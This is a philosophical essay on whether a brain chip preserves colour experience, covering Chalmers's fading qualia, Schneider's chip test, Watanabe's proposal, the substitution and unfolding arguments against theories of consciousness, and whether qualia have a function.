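Neither position settles whether tomatoes still look red to the patient with the chip in the way they used to. An alien's experience might be rich but quite unlike hers, so the existence of conscious aliens would not show whether a rough copy of her colour area was close enough to preserve her experience of red.

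## What the person with the replaced parts can tell us

Doctors can ask the patient whether tomatoes still look red to her. Chalmers says of trying the switch on himself that there is "no point performing the experiment" because he already knows what he would report. If the patient's answer is just as predictable, it is unclear how much her doctors can learn from it.

### What a certain report is worth

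A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis if we were more likely to find it with the hypothesis true than with it false. The likelihood ratio divides the first probability by the second, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For the patient, the ratio is

P(she reports no change, if her experience survived) ÷ P(she reports no change, if it did not)

Suppose one of her doctors starts with a probability of 0.6 that her experience of colour survived. His odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the chip preserves her functional organisation, she is certain to say that nothing has changed, whether or not she still experiences colour. Her report has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying his odds by 1 leaves them at 1.5, and his probability stays at 0.6. It would stay there even if he questioned her every day for a year or repeated the operation on a thousand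 people, because each new report would also multiply the odds by 1.

Doctors can usually learn more than this by asking. Suppose they worry that some eye drops dull people's colour vision, and that 90 per cent of patients whose colours stay the same say that nothing has changed, but so do 30 per cent of those whose colours have dulled. A report of no change multiplies the odds that a patient's colours are the same by 3, so a doctor who put the probability at 0.6 would raise it to about 0.82. The report is evidence because duller colours usually affect what people say, whereas with a perfect chip, losing colour would have no such effect.

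A real chip might be faulty, so the patient's report is useful evidence about whether it works. Suppose the doctor gives a probability of 0.5 that the chip works and, separately, 0.6 that experience depends only on functional organisation. For simplicity, he assumes that her colour experience survived only if both are true, so he starts with a probability of 0.3 that it did. She will always report no change if the chip works, and will do so one time in five if it is faulty. When she reports no change, his probability that the chip works rises to about 0.83, and his probability that her colour experience survived rises to 0.5. Further tests of her colour vision could raise the second probability close to 0.6 but never above it, because her answers are not evidence about whether experience depends only on functional organisation.

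Chalmers can still raise the 0.6 by argument. Someone who accepts that attentive people notice large changes in their experience should become more confident once she works out what the patient would say. She can do that before the operation, so hearing the patient say it adds no evidence, though it might make the argument more vivid.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, make a similar point against biological naturalists who grant that a chip could process information exactly as neurons do but deny that it could be conscious. They argue that no experiment could support this view, because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on people's reports or behavior. By the same reasoning, a functionalist can't cite the patient's cheerful report as evidence that such a chip could be conscious.

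Klatzmann and Doerig add that these biological naturalists would always have to doubt a blind patient who reports seeing something when electrodes stimulate the visual cortex. That claim goes too far, because the cortex that responds to the electrodes is alive. Also, nobody could be certain beforehand that the patient would report seeing anything, since the stimulation might have done nothing. So the report is ordinary evidence, unlike a report from someone whose visual cortex is a chip.

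### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people could learn something by trying the chips themselves. She proposed a "Chip Test" in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel 2020) explains how the test would work and then criticises it.

Schneider's question is practical because some people hope to move their minds onto silicon, which might last longer than a brain and allow backups. If silicon cannot support experience, moving would be a kind of suicide, even if the resulting machine assured the person's family that all was well. She gives two reasons to take seriously the possibility that silicon cannot support experience. First, the chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter to life, so they might matter to consciousness too. Second, people do a lot of sophisticated processing unconsciously,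 such as working out an object's three-dimensional shape from the light reaching their eyes, and chips might do all their processing that way.

In the test, surgeons suppress activity in one small part of a person's brain and let a chip do that part's work. She then examines her experience for anything missing. If she notices a loss, she says so and the surgeons stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next part. The chips pass if the surgeons replace her whole brain without her ever noticing a loss.

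Each replaced part must be smaller than any region that a serious theory treats as the basis of consciousness. Otherwise a single step might remove all her experience and leave nobody to notice the loss. A single failure would not show that silicon is unsuitable, because the surgeons might have connected the chip badly. Only a long run of failures despite good engineering would be evidence against silicon. Schneider also excludes "sham" chips, which are designed to send the rest of the brain a false signal that they are conscious.

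Unlike Chalmers, Schneider does not assume that the chips are exact copies. She thinks that silicon will always differ from neurons at a fine enough scale, and that whether the two can match at a coarser scale is an open question. We therefore can't be certain beforehand that the person will report no loss. But if the person does report a loss, the chip must have affected the rest of the brain differently from the tissue it replaced, so a chip that had the right effects but produced no experience would pass Schneider's test.

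### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". People who already believe that silicon can support consciousness don't need it. People who doubt this want a test because they don't trust someone with a silicon brain who says she is conscious. But the test relies on what she says during the operation, as more and more of her brain becomes silicon, and Schneider doesn't explain why doubters should trust that.

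The difficulty arises on either of two views of introspection. If introspection is a fallible process that gathers information about experience, a doubter should worry that the chips will cause errors in it. Some philosophers instead think genuine introspection cannot go wrong, because a judgement counts as introspective only if it is directed at an experience. A doubter who agrees with them should worry that the person has stopped introspecting and is only producing the same words by some other process.

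Udell and Schwitzgebel explain the error much as an opponent of Chalmers could explain why Dave misses the switch. They imagine a single module in the brain that queries other regions and uses their replies to produce the person's judgments about what she is experiencing. If a chip replaces the region that normally produces thirst and sends the usual reply, she concludes, after careful attention, that she is still thirsty, whether or not the chip produces a feeling of thirst. The engineers need not have designed the chip to deceive her, because they only had to copy what the region did.

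Udell and Schwitzgebel admit that real introspection is surely messier, but the same problem arises for any process that depends on signals from the replaced parts. Schneider could reply that people are trustworthy early in the operation, when their brains are almost entirely biological. That would help only if any loss happened early and was one they would notice. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume either, and point out that people sometimes make a mistake more easily when they slide into it slowly.

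They still see a more modest use for the test. Replacing a whole brain at once might produce a machine that behaves correctly but works very differently inside, perhaps with signals that never loop back. Replacing one part at a time might expose the difference. The result could matter to supporters of integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. But some of its advocates hold that conventional computer hardware cannot be conscious, so they would want to inspect the chips as well as listen to the person. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to criticise the view that such hardware cannot be conscious.

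Schwitzgebel (2024) makes the same complaint about Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. We trust Dave when he describes his experience, while someone who is undecided about silicon does not trust Robot. Joe is somewhere between them. We could extend our trust in Dave along the row towards Robot, or our distrust of Robot back towards Dave, and Schwitzgebel thinks the situation is too symmetrical for us to know which to do.

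Chalmers answers the point about symmetry. The doubter distrusts Robot because she suspects that Robot has no experience at all. That reason doesn't apply to Joe, who is conscious by assumption, so she can trust him and still distrust Robot.

Schwitzgebel's other point is harder to answer, because signals like the ones in the thirst example would mislead Joe too. He compares Joe to someone with excellent eyesight who calls a red tree green because a device turns the tree's red light green before it reaches her eyes. Seeing how the error would arise makes it less plausible that the error could never happen. However, the explanation assumes that introspection depends on signals from the experience, and not on the experience itself.

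### Whether she is better placed than her doctors

If that assumption is false, the patient might know more than her doctors, because they have only her words, her behaviour and their measurements, while she either has the experience of seeing red or lacks it.

A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience, such as "I am seeing bright red". On a functional account, the chip preserves such judgements, so the patient judges just as confidently that she is seeing red whether or not she is. If these judgements are her only evidence, her likelihood ratio is 1, the same as her doctors'.

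Some philosophers think that she has better evidence than that. Udell and Schwitzgebel mention "containment" views, on which a proper introspective judgement includes the experience itself, as if the patient thought "I am experiencing *this*" with the look of red in place of the last word. On such a view she is directly acquainted with the red and does not have to infer it from a signal.

If the patient is acquainted with her experiences and still experiences red, that experience is part of her evidence. She could not have this evidence if her colours had gone, so she can be certain that they have not. If they have gone, she lacks this evidence and has no good reason to believe that she sees red. But on the functional account she makes the same judgement in both cases, so it is well founded only if she still experiences red.

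Dreams are a rough parallel. A woman at her desk may know that she is awake, even though she might feel equally sure in a dream. Knowing this while awake doesn't give her a method that would have worked in the dream. Similarly, if the patient does see red, she may know that she does, but no check available to her would have warned her if she did not. She could ask herself whether she is really introspecting or only going through the motions, but she would give the same answer in either case.

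Even if acquaintance gives her this knowledge, she cannot pass it on. Her doctors hear the same words in either case, so their ratio is still 1. She also learns only about her present experience. If the chip has made red things look blue, she is acquainted with the blue. To notice the change, she would have to remember the red, and the chip may supply the remembered colour too.

Thesis (b) says in part that the patient's own observation cannot answer the question. That part is therefore too strong if acquaintance is a kind of observation, because she might then know that she experiences colour now, if she does. She still could not rule out by looking that her colour experiences had changed since the operation.

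### People who deny that they are blind

Some people seem to be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, people who have gone blind through brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers accepts that they believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. A sincere report of experience can therefore be wrong about an entire sense.

He thinks this tells us little about Joe, because the patients are not fully rational. Once someone's ability to form beliefs is damaged, he says, she might believe anything, even that she is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. The patients also confabulate, which means they make things up without knowing it, but Joe shows no signs of either problem.

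The two cases differ, but the difference doesn't clearly help Chalmers. A blind woman who insists that she can see walks into chairs and can't say what her doctor is holding up. If she reasoned well, she could conclude from this evidence that she was blind, however things seemed to her. But Joe catches the ball, names the colours of the uniforms and passes every eye test, so however well he reasons, he will find no evidence that anything is wrong.

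Joe could learn of his mistake only from his experience itself. Chalmers can say that a conscious person is directly aware of his experience and does not need to bump into chairs to learn that it has faded. But that requires the fading to affect what Joe judges, and on the functional account it cannot. Blindness denial shows that people can go on believing they see after they have lost their sight, though it does not show that someone as clear-headed as Joe could be wrong about his experience.

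### Watanabe's machine hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, agrees that nobody can test a machine for consciousness from outside. His proposal, which is still theoretical, is to connect a machine to our own brains and see for ourselves whether it is conscious. In an interview for Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, he compares building conscious machines without such a test to developing aircraft on the airless moon, where nobody could try out a prototype.

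The test relies on the fact that each hemisphere of the brain handles the opposite side of the visual field, so the right hemisphere handles what lies to a person's left. In Watanabe's plan, a machine replaces one hemisphere, for example the right. Surgeons cut the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres, the largest of which is the corpus callosum, and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. The cut fibres grow onto the sheet, which carries signals between the living hemisphere and the machine. If the person then experiences the left side of the scene, Watanabe says, we must conclude that visual consciousness has arisen in the machine.

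If a person with an artificial hemisphere sees something on the left, it does not follow that the machine is conscious. People with visual implants also see things because of artificial signals, and the implant need not be conscious. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that if the machine communicates only as a natural hemisphere would, it must be producing any detailed experience the person has on that side. His argument depends on what he calls the "master-master" arrangement, in which each hemisphere produces its own half of visual experience. He thinks the fibres between the hemispheres carry too little for either to reproduce the other's half in full.

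Watanabe's evidence for this arrangement comes from people whose surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel prize for his research on them, concluded that they had two separate streams of consciousness. But The Psychologist reports that Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients over several years and found signs that each still had a single, unified consciousness. If Pinto is right, Watanabe loses much of his reason for thinking that each hemisphere is conscious separately.

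Suppose the arrangement holds anyway, and the person looks ahead and says she sees one continuous scene, with nothing missing on the left. Her living left hemisphere produces these words, as the left hemisphere does in most people. If the machine sends it the same signals her right hemisphere would have sent, she will say this whether or not the machine is conscious. So Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection also applies to Watanabe's test. A report that half the scene was missing would show only that the machine had not sent those signals.

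Watanabe also describes a result that would be much harder to explain away. Suppose the person looks at two tomatoes on her left, one after the other, and exactly the same signals cross the sheet both times. If she can still tell the tomatoes apart by how they look, something other than those signals must be responsible. Her report would then be evidence, because someone who thought the machine sent only ordinary signals would not have expected it.

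But ordinary physics does not allow this result, as Watanabe admits. If her left hemisphere is in the same state each time and receives the same signals, it will produce the same words, apart from random variation. She might experience a difference that she could not mention, but then there would be no result to report. Watanabe thinks something like this already happens in healthy brains, since people see and describe a single scene although the hemispheres do not exchange all their visual information.

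To explain how, he divides brain activity into its average over time and the irregular fluctuations around that average. The average carries what a person is conscious of, and the fluctuations are consciousness itself. The fluctuations are chaotic, so a tiny change in one place eventually affects the whole brain, but tracing the effects back to their source would require infinitely precise measurements. He concludes that what passes between the hemispheres is not information in the normal sense.

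This does not remove the difficulty. If the fluctuations cross the sheet and affect what the person says, they are signals, even if no scientist can decode them, and an unconscious machine might be able to send the same ones. If they do not cross, her left hemisphere has no information that the tomatoes differ. Watanabe's test avoids the audience problem only if the result that known physics rules out occurs.

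Watanabe also suggests a version with laboratory animals that keep both of their living hemispheres. Researchers would replace the connection between the hemispheres with an artificial one that could filter out the fluctuations. An animal would then have to match something on its left with something on its right. If it succeeded with the full connection and failed with the filtered one, Watanabe would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. The result would be an interesting discovery about how the hemispheres cooperate, but it would show at most that the task depends on the fluctuations. An animal would also fail if the filter removed an ordinary signal it needed for the comparison.

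## What outside measurement can settle

Since the patient's words cannot show whether she still sees red, her doctors might scan her brain. They could learn which cells are firing and what signals the chip sends, but not how tomatoes look to her. To infer her experience from the scan, they would need a theory of how brains relate to experience, and some reason to trust it.

### How scientists test a theory of consciousness

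In *Falsification and consciousness*, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel describe how to test a theory of consciousness. Researchers use the theory to predict a subject's experience from data about her brain. Separately, they infer her experience from what she says or does, such as which button she presses. If the theory predicts that she is seeing a cat and she reports a dog, the mismatch counts against the theory.

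Let *o* be all the data from one trial, pred(*o*) the set of experiences that the theory allows, and inf(*o*) the experience that the researchers infer. The trial counts against the theory when

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. Experiments that do without reports still need an inference. Researchers may track a person's involuntary eye movements instead of asking what she sees, but only because they have already learned which movements go with which reports.

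Kleiner and Hoel contrast this with research on temperature. A physicist who thinks that temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure the motion, then check the predicted temperature with a thermometer, which gives an independent measurement. A neuroscientist has no independent way to measure experience, because the scan and the report both come from the physical state of the brain.

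This contrast assumes that experience is not itself a physical state. If temperature is molecular motion, a thermometer responds to molecules too. Someone who thinks that seeing red is a kind of brain activity can say that the report responds to the experience in the same way. But she still has to say which activity it is, and whether it also occurs in the patient's chip.

### The same report from a different system

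Suppose the patient looks at a tomato before her operation and again afterwards, and says "red" both times. Three simple theories make these predictions:

| Theory | Predicted before | Predicted after | Inferred both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour experience requires living neurons in the colour area | red | no colour | red |
| Colour experience depends on functional organisation | red | red | red |
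| People experience whatever they report | red | red | red |

For the theory about living neurons, the operation is what Kleiner and Hoel call a substitution. It exchanges one physical system for another and keeps the inferred experience the same, but the theory's predictions before and after have nothing in common. The inferred experience therefore cannot match both predictions. In this case the mismatch comes after the operation. If she had said "no colour" both times, it would have come before.

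They argue that nearly every current theory faces substitutions like this for every possible report. For example, engineers can build two artificial neural networks that give the same outputs but have different hidden layers. Nobody has to build a substitute for a whole brain, because a theory is false if it is wrong about any system that could exist. The argument assumes only that the theory makes more than one prediction and that the internal data can vary while the report stays the same. If both assumptions hold, either the theory is false or researchers have been inferring the wrong experience from every kind of report.

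A biological naturalist will reject this choice. She can say that the word "red" is good evidence of seeing red when living tissue produces it, but poor evidence when a chip has replaced some of that tissue. The proof rules this out because it assumes that the same report is evidence of the same experience in every system.

Kleiner and Hoel consider a similar restriction, under which only human reports would count, and object that it would make the behaviour of other animals worthless as evidence. Researchers do study consciousness in octopuses and their relatives, whose nervous systems are very unlike ours. But the naturalist could trust the behaviour of octopuses, which have living neurons, and still distrust the patient's reports. Those reports therefore don't refute her theory, but only because she has decided in advance that they can't count against it.

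The theory that people experience whatever they report has the opposite problem. Its predictions come from the same data that researchers use to infer experience, so they can never conflict with those inferences. Kleiner and Hoel prove that experiments add nothing in such a case. They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory too, if that theory equates experience with reportable information.

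Theories of consciousness therefore face a dilemma. If prediction and inference can vary independently, some substitution will falsify the theory, and if they can't, no experiment can test it. Kleiner and Hoel see two ways out. One is a looser connection between prediction and inference, though they know of no theory that provides it. The other is that experience changes brain activity in ways that physical causes alone would not, an effect researchers could look for.

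### Whether functionalists escape

In the table, the theory about functional organisation gives the right answer both times. Ganesh (2020) argues in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that this protects a broad class of functionalist theories. Replacing neurons with circuits changes the internal data, but this counts against a theory only if the theory's prediction also changes.

One of his examples is a tollbooth with an electronic counter that cycles through eight states. Engineers can build it with or without feedback connections. One version might store a given place in the count as 100 and the other as 111. A theory based only on the place in the count makes the same prediction for both versions, but one based on the wiring may not.

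This reply is good as far as it goes, but Ganesh also wrongly assumes that two systems with the same inputs and outputs must pass through the same functional states. A third counter could have a separate state for each total number of cars and look up the right display for each. It would behave like the others without having eight recurring states. A functionalist could treat all states that lead to the same future behaviour as one, but then inputs and outputs alone would determine her predictions, and the other half of the dilemma would apply.

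*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) generalizes this argument. Many programs can compute the same function, just as there are many ways to sort a list, and one of these programs is the shortest. Suppose a theory predicts experience from the details of the program that a system runs. If the theory makes a different prediction for the shortest program, then replacing the original program with the shortest one is a substitution. If it makes the same prediction for both, whatever the original program was, then the prediction depends only on inputs and outputs.

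Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance avoids Hoel's argument because it predicts very little. It applies only to functional isomorphs, so it does not cover a system that gives the same answers as the patient but is organised differently inside. To predict which systems are conscious, Chalmers would need a further theory about which kinds of organisation matter, and Hoel's argument would apply to that theory.

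Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning can avoid this problem. A person's responses change as she learns, so a fixed table of answers that matched hers today would fail to match them tomorrow. He adds that present language models do not learn in this way, and concludes that they are not conscious, since no testable and informative theory could imply that they were. This conclusion follows only if a testable theory covers everything that is conscious, which someone who accepts thesis (b) will deny. A theory based on continual learning also would not help the patient's doctors. A perfect chip would learn just as the missing neurons would have, so the theory would predict no difference.

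### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a more definite answer about the chip. According to the theory, a system's consciousness is its integrated information, the information that the whole generates beyond what its parts generate separately. To calculate the amount, called Φ (phi), one works out how far the system's present state narrows down its possible past and future states, then cuts the system in two where the cut makes the least difference. Φ is the amount of this information lost through that cut.

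In the three-cell circuit, A and B send signals to C, but C sends none back. Blocking signals from C to A and B therefore changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is zero for any feed-forward system, where signals never return to a part they have already passed through. The cortex has a lot of feedback, so its Φ can be high.

Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, point out that integrated information theory puts no limit on the kind of material, so silicon chips are legitimate candidates for consciousness. The theory is therefore not a form of biological naturalism. It holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Tononi and Koch claim that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but a conventional digital computer emulating the same brain would not.

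According to integrated information theory, experience depends on the physical hardware, so a functional isomorph could lack the original's experience. Whether the patient still sees red would therefore depend on how the engineers built her chip. Her colours might survive if it contains one circuit for each missing neuron, with the same feedback between them, but they might not if it contains an ordinary processor that calculates what the neurons would have done, even though it sends the same signals. Chalmers would accept that the processor preserves her experience as long as the states in its memory depended on one another as the neurons' states did.

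### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against every theory of this kind. They rely on the mathematical result that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

A warning light shows how unfolding works. It comes on when a signal arrives and stays on because its output feeds back into its input. To imitate it for three steps without feedback, an engineer can put three copies in a row. Each copy receives the signal for its own step and the previous copy's output, and comes on if either is on. If a signal arrives only at the second step, both devices are off after the first step and on after the second and third. The feed-forward version needs more parts because it needs a separate copy for each step.

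An unfolded version of a whole brain would say "red" whenever the original did. Integrated information theory predicts experience in the original and none in the unfolded version. Lamme's recurrent processing theory makes the same prediction, because it treats feedback as essential to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science". They are false if researchers accept the unfolded system's reports, and untestable if their defenders reject any report that conflicts with the theory.

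Defenders of integrated information theory accept the case but reject the conclusion. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious feed-forward system could do anything a conscious system does, however complex the behaviour. They regard this as a consequence of the theory and see no reason to treat an unfolded brain's reports as evidence. They would treat a human being's reports differently because they start from the conscious experience that each of us knows from our own case.

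Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this undermines the theory's own foundations. Its axioms are supposed to describe features that every experience has, such as being unified. But if Φ makes no difference to what anyone reports, nobody can trust the reports that support the axioms.

This serious objection puts the theory's supporters in the same position as the patient. Even if a supporter is directly acquainted with the unity of her own experience, her unfolded duplicate would write the same papers and defend the same axioms. So other people would have to check the axioms against their own experience.

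In another reply, *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that the unfolding argument describes functions coarsely, and that theories which require feedback may be compatible with functionalism. Whether a system has feedback could be part of its functional organisation at a finer grain. By Chalmers's definition it is, since the unfolded light has three components instead of one. An unfolded brain would not be a functional isomorph of the original, so the argument does not refute theories that make experience depend on organisation.

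The two systems would also behave differently in some circumstances. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolded networks tend to diverge from the originals when someone interferes with them, and they cannot repair themselves. Unfolding a network the size of a human brain might take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. This would not change what the laws of nature allow in principle, but it would mean that no laboratory will have to decide whether to believe an unfolded brain's reports.

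Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, combines unfolding with gradual replacement. Tiny robots replace a person's neurons, but a conventional computer runs a feed-forward program that does the robots' calculations and sends them the results by radio. Cerullo argues that integrated information theory gives this arrangement a Φ of zero, so the person's qualia would fade while their behaviour stayed the same. If the neurons were left in place and control switched back and forth between them and the robots, the person's qualia would "dance", disappearing and returning with each switch.

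Cerullo says the person would be aware of the fading but unable to act on it or report it. Chalmers had already rejected this description when Searle proposed it. The argument works better with a person like Joe, who does not notice the fading. Φ is also unlikely to be zero while many living neurons still send signals to one another in loops. According to the theory, these neurons should have some experience, though less and less of it.

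A supporter of integrated information theory can accept that Joe is wrong about his own experience. She already believes that an unconscious system could describe a sunset, so she can easily believe that a conscious one could describe its own experience badly. The fading qualia argument gives her and the biological naturalist the same reason to doubt their theories, but no measurement of Joe could force her to give hers up.

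### Replaying a brain's activity

Neural substitution changes a brain's material but keeps its pattern of cause and effect. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum describe a thought experiment that instead keeps the living neurons and removes their effects on one another. They start from the hypothesis that neural firing causes consciousness and ask at each stage whether the reader still believes it.

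A woman sees a green light and presses a button to show she has seen it. Meanwhile, a device records every time any neuron in her brain fires.

1. **Replay.** The experimenters attach an electrode to every neuron and force each one to repeat its recorded activity. The neurons fire exactly as before, and her finger presses the button because the cells that control it fire too. But the neurons no longer cause one another to fire. If cell *a* originally made cell *b* fire, *b* now fires at the same moment because of its electrode.
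2. **Disconnection.** The experimenters use light to block the receptors at every synapse, so that signals can no longer cross. This makes no difference to the firing, which the electrodes already controlled.
3. **Separation.** Surgeons cut the visual cortex free and then take it out of her head, keeping the tissue alive. The electrodes go on replaying the same activity in both parts. If she still sees green, further cuts should not matter either, and the surgeons could eventually scatter her neurons one by one across the world.

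If a certain pattern of firing is enough for an experience, there is no obvious stage at which the experience would end, because the pattern is the same at every stage. Yet few people will believe that scattered neurons see green. Gidon and colleagues add that one could also record and replay other processes, such as changes in calcium or the release of transmitters. The experiment therefore challenges the assumption that an experience depends only on what happens in each neuron, and not on what makes it happen.

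Theories differ on when she would stop seeing green. Integrated information theory implies that she stops at the replay, because the electrodes override the neurons' effects on one another. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that she stops only when the surgeons move the tissue and change the field. Gidon and colleagues find nothing in Crick and Koch's theory, or in recurrent processing theory, that implies she stops at all. Supporters of recurrent processing could answer that feedback requires one region to really affect another, but they would then need to explain why that effect matters in addition to the firing it produces.

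Searle's view does not clearly imply whether replaying the activity of every cell in a brain would produce experience, because he never specified which causal powers of the brain produce consciousness. That is a weakness in his position, but the experiment is also a problem for his critics. Replaying the activity of every cell in a heart would still pump blood. If the same replay in a brain would not produce experience, then consciousness differs from pumping blood in a way that needs explaining.

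In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, the same three researchers simulated a small version of the experiment. Their artificial visual system has five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activates at most one node and makes only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it through a feedback device, which measures each neuron's voltage and injects current only when the voltage differs from the recording.

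When they showed the system red light during the replay, the device supplied the missing current, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the device had nothing to correct and injected no current. The neurons behaved just as they would have with the device switched off, but they could no longer have responded differently to another colour, because the device would have stopped them.

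This is awkward for a functionalist who defines organisation by every row of the table, including rows that never occur. She seems to have to say that a device that does nothing can remove an experience by being ready to act. This is a sharper version of Bishop's case, in which dummies run through a fixed sequence of states. She could accept the result, since her definition of organisation includes readiness to respond. Or she could say that only the neurons count as the system and the device is an outside influence, but without a rule about where the system ends, that looks like a convenient choice.

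No recording of the woman's firing neurons could show which theory is right, because the recordings from the original event and the replay are identical. Her pressing the button doesn't help either, since the electrodes make her press it. Scientists could disturb one neuron and watch the rest to discover that the neurons no longer affect one another, but this wouldn't show whether experience depends on those effects.

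Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might provide clues. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, an implant that controlled too much of the visual cortex could reduce what a blind person sees instead of improving it. But if the implant imposed exactly the activity that normally accompanies rich vision, the person would report rich vision whether or not experience requires this interaction. A report of poorer vision would more probably mean that the implant had failed to copy the activity.

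### Indirect grounds for an answer

Such experiments do not change the doctor's 0.6 probability that experience depends only on functional organisation. He might still revise it by considering which theory is simplest, which best fits research on ordinary brains, and how closely the patient resembles people he already takes to be conscious.

Simplicity seems to favour organisational invariance. A law that requires both the right organisation and living tissue for experience has one more condition than a law that requires only the organisation, and the extra condition explains no additional observations. But a biological naturalist may think it simpler still to say that experience is a kind of brain activity, with no further law to connect them. People who disagree about what needs explaining will disagree about which theory explains it most simply. Simple theories can also have surprising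 consequences. Tononi accepts that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Kleiner and Hoel remark that it may be parsimonious to suppose that many physical systems are conscious.

Other scientists use simplicity too. A physicist whose ten measurements lie close to a straight line will prefer the line to a complicated curve that passes through every point. But she can check her choice by taking an eleventh measurement where the line and the curve diverge. The doctor has no such measurement to take, so he can't test his preference for the simpler theory.

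Research on ordinary brains can eliminate some theories. If a theory predicts that activity in one region produces colour experience, and people with that activity often report no colour, researchers have good reason to drop it. But many theories fit the same results. To show this, Cerullo invented a theory that consciousness is information that travels in loops. It does as well as integrated information theory at explaining why people stay conscious without a cerebellum and why cutting the connection between the hemispheres might produce two conscious systems. According to Hoel, even a carefully planned contest between integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory led to accusations of pseudoscience.

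A measure's success in ordinary brains is also little evidence that it will work in altered ones. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, explains that researchers usually follow Chalmers in looking for the smallest neural system whose activity is sufficient for an experience. They do not claim that the activity is necessary, partly because that would rule out silicon brain parts by definition. A doctor who finds that the patient lacks the usual neural activity for red therefore cannot conclude that she does not see red, because something else might also be sufficient for the experience.

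Researchers would be just as hasty to conclude that organisation is enough for consciousness, because ordinary brains always combine organisation with living tissue. Testing a brain with a perfect chip would not help, because researchers would again be relying on the person's reports, which the chip preserves whether or not it preserves consciousness.

Scientists often apply theories far beyond the cases they have tested. Astronomers used physics tested on Earth to work out how the centre of the Sun produces energy, and later checked the theory by detecting neutrinos that came from there. Researchers can detect no comparable signal from the patient's experience, unless that experience affects the brain in some way that the brain's physical state does not already explain.

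We ordinarily judge other minds by their similarity to known cases. A woman whose dog yelps when someone steps on its paw concludes that the dog is in pain, because it behaves as she would and has a nervous system like hers. The patient is much more like us than the dog is. She talks, she remembers seeing red, and nearly all of her brain is living human tissue, so it would be unreasonable to doubt that she is conscious at all.

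Her experience of colour is harder to judge, because her chip functions like the missing tissue but is made of different material. Counting similarities will not help the doctor unless he knows which ones matter to experience, and that is what he was trying to find out. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they test a drug on mice, which resemble people only in some ways, but they can settle it by giving the drug to people and seeing whether it works.

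## Whether leaving out qualia leaves out a function

The doctor would have some evidence if the chip failed to do part of the missing tissue's work. According to thesis (c), it would fail in this way, because a substitute whose designers ignore qualia lacks functionality that the brain needs. But nobody can test this prediction without defining "functionality", and writers on the subject use the word to mean quite different things.

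### Three senses of "functionality"

In the most familiar sense, functionality means effects on behaviour. An experience of red has functionality in this sense if the patient would say or do something different without it, even if only in a situation she never meets. A chip that preserves her functional organisation preserves all these dispositions by definition. In this sense, thesis (c) implies that engineers who ignore qualia will never make such a chip, however well they copy everything else.

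An experience might instead affect how the brain does something without changing what the person does. For example, two shoppers might pick the same ripe tomato, one because it looks red and the other on a hunch, with different things happening in their heads. Similarly, the processing inside the patient's chip could differ a great deal from that in the tissue it replaced. But if the chip sends the same signals at the same times, the rest of her brain carries on as before, and it is hard to see why the chip would also have to work like the tissue internally.

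People also use "function" to mean value to the person. In 1998 the philosopher Charles Siewert asked whether you would agree to become a zombie in return for a reward. As Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) retell the offer in *Consciousness matters*, you would keep all your skills, including the ability to report on your mental states, but never feel anything again. They expect most people to refuse, except perhaps to save someone they love or to cure cancer. If the chip has taken away the look of red, the patient has lost something she would have wanted to keep, even though she will never complain. Thesis (c) is then true about value, but it no longer describes a fault in the chip.

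In Allsop's looser usage, redness itself is a function, so thesis (c) is true by definition for any chip that lacks redness. We therefore learn nothing from it about what would go wrong in the patient's brain.

### What qualia might be doing

Daniel Dennett thought philosophers neglected a simple question about conscious experience, "then what happens?" (quoted in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*). Scientists have proposed many answers, such as flexible attention and coping with new situations. But *What is consciousness and what it is for* points out that many of them ignore the felt side of consciousness, so they do not explain what qualia add.

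Qualia may have no function. Thomas Huxley, a nineteenth-century biologist, compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting its machinery. If he was right, leaving out qualia changes neither behaviour nor processing, and the patient can lose only the value that her qualia had for her.

If functionalism is right, seeing red is a state with particular causes and effects, and a chip that reproduces all of them would have the quale even if its designers never considered it. Similarly, a simulation of every driver on a busy motorway will produce traffic jams that nobody planned. A chip that only sorted wavelengths might well leave out qualia, but it would also leave out many of the replaced tissue's other functions.

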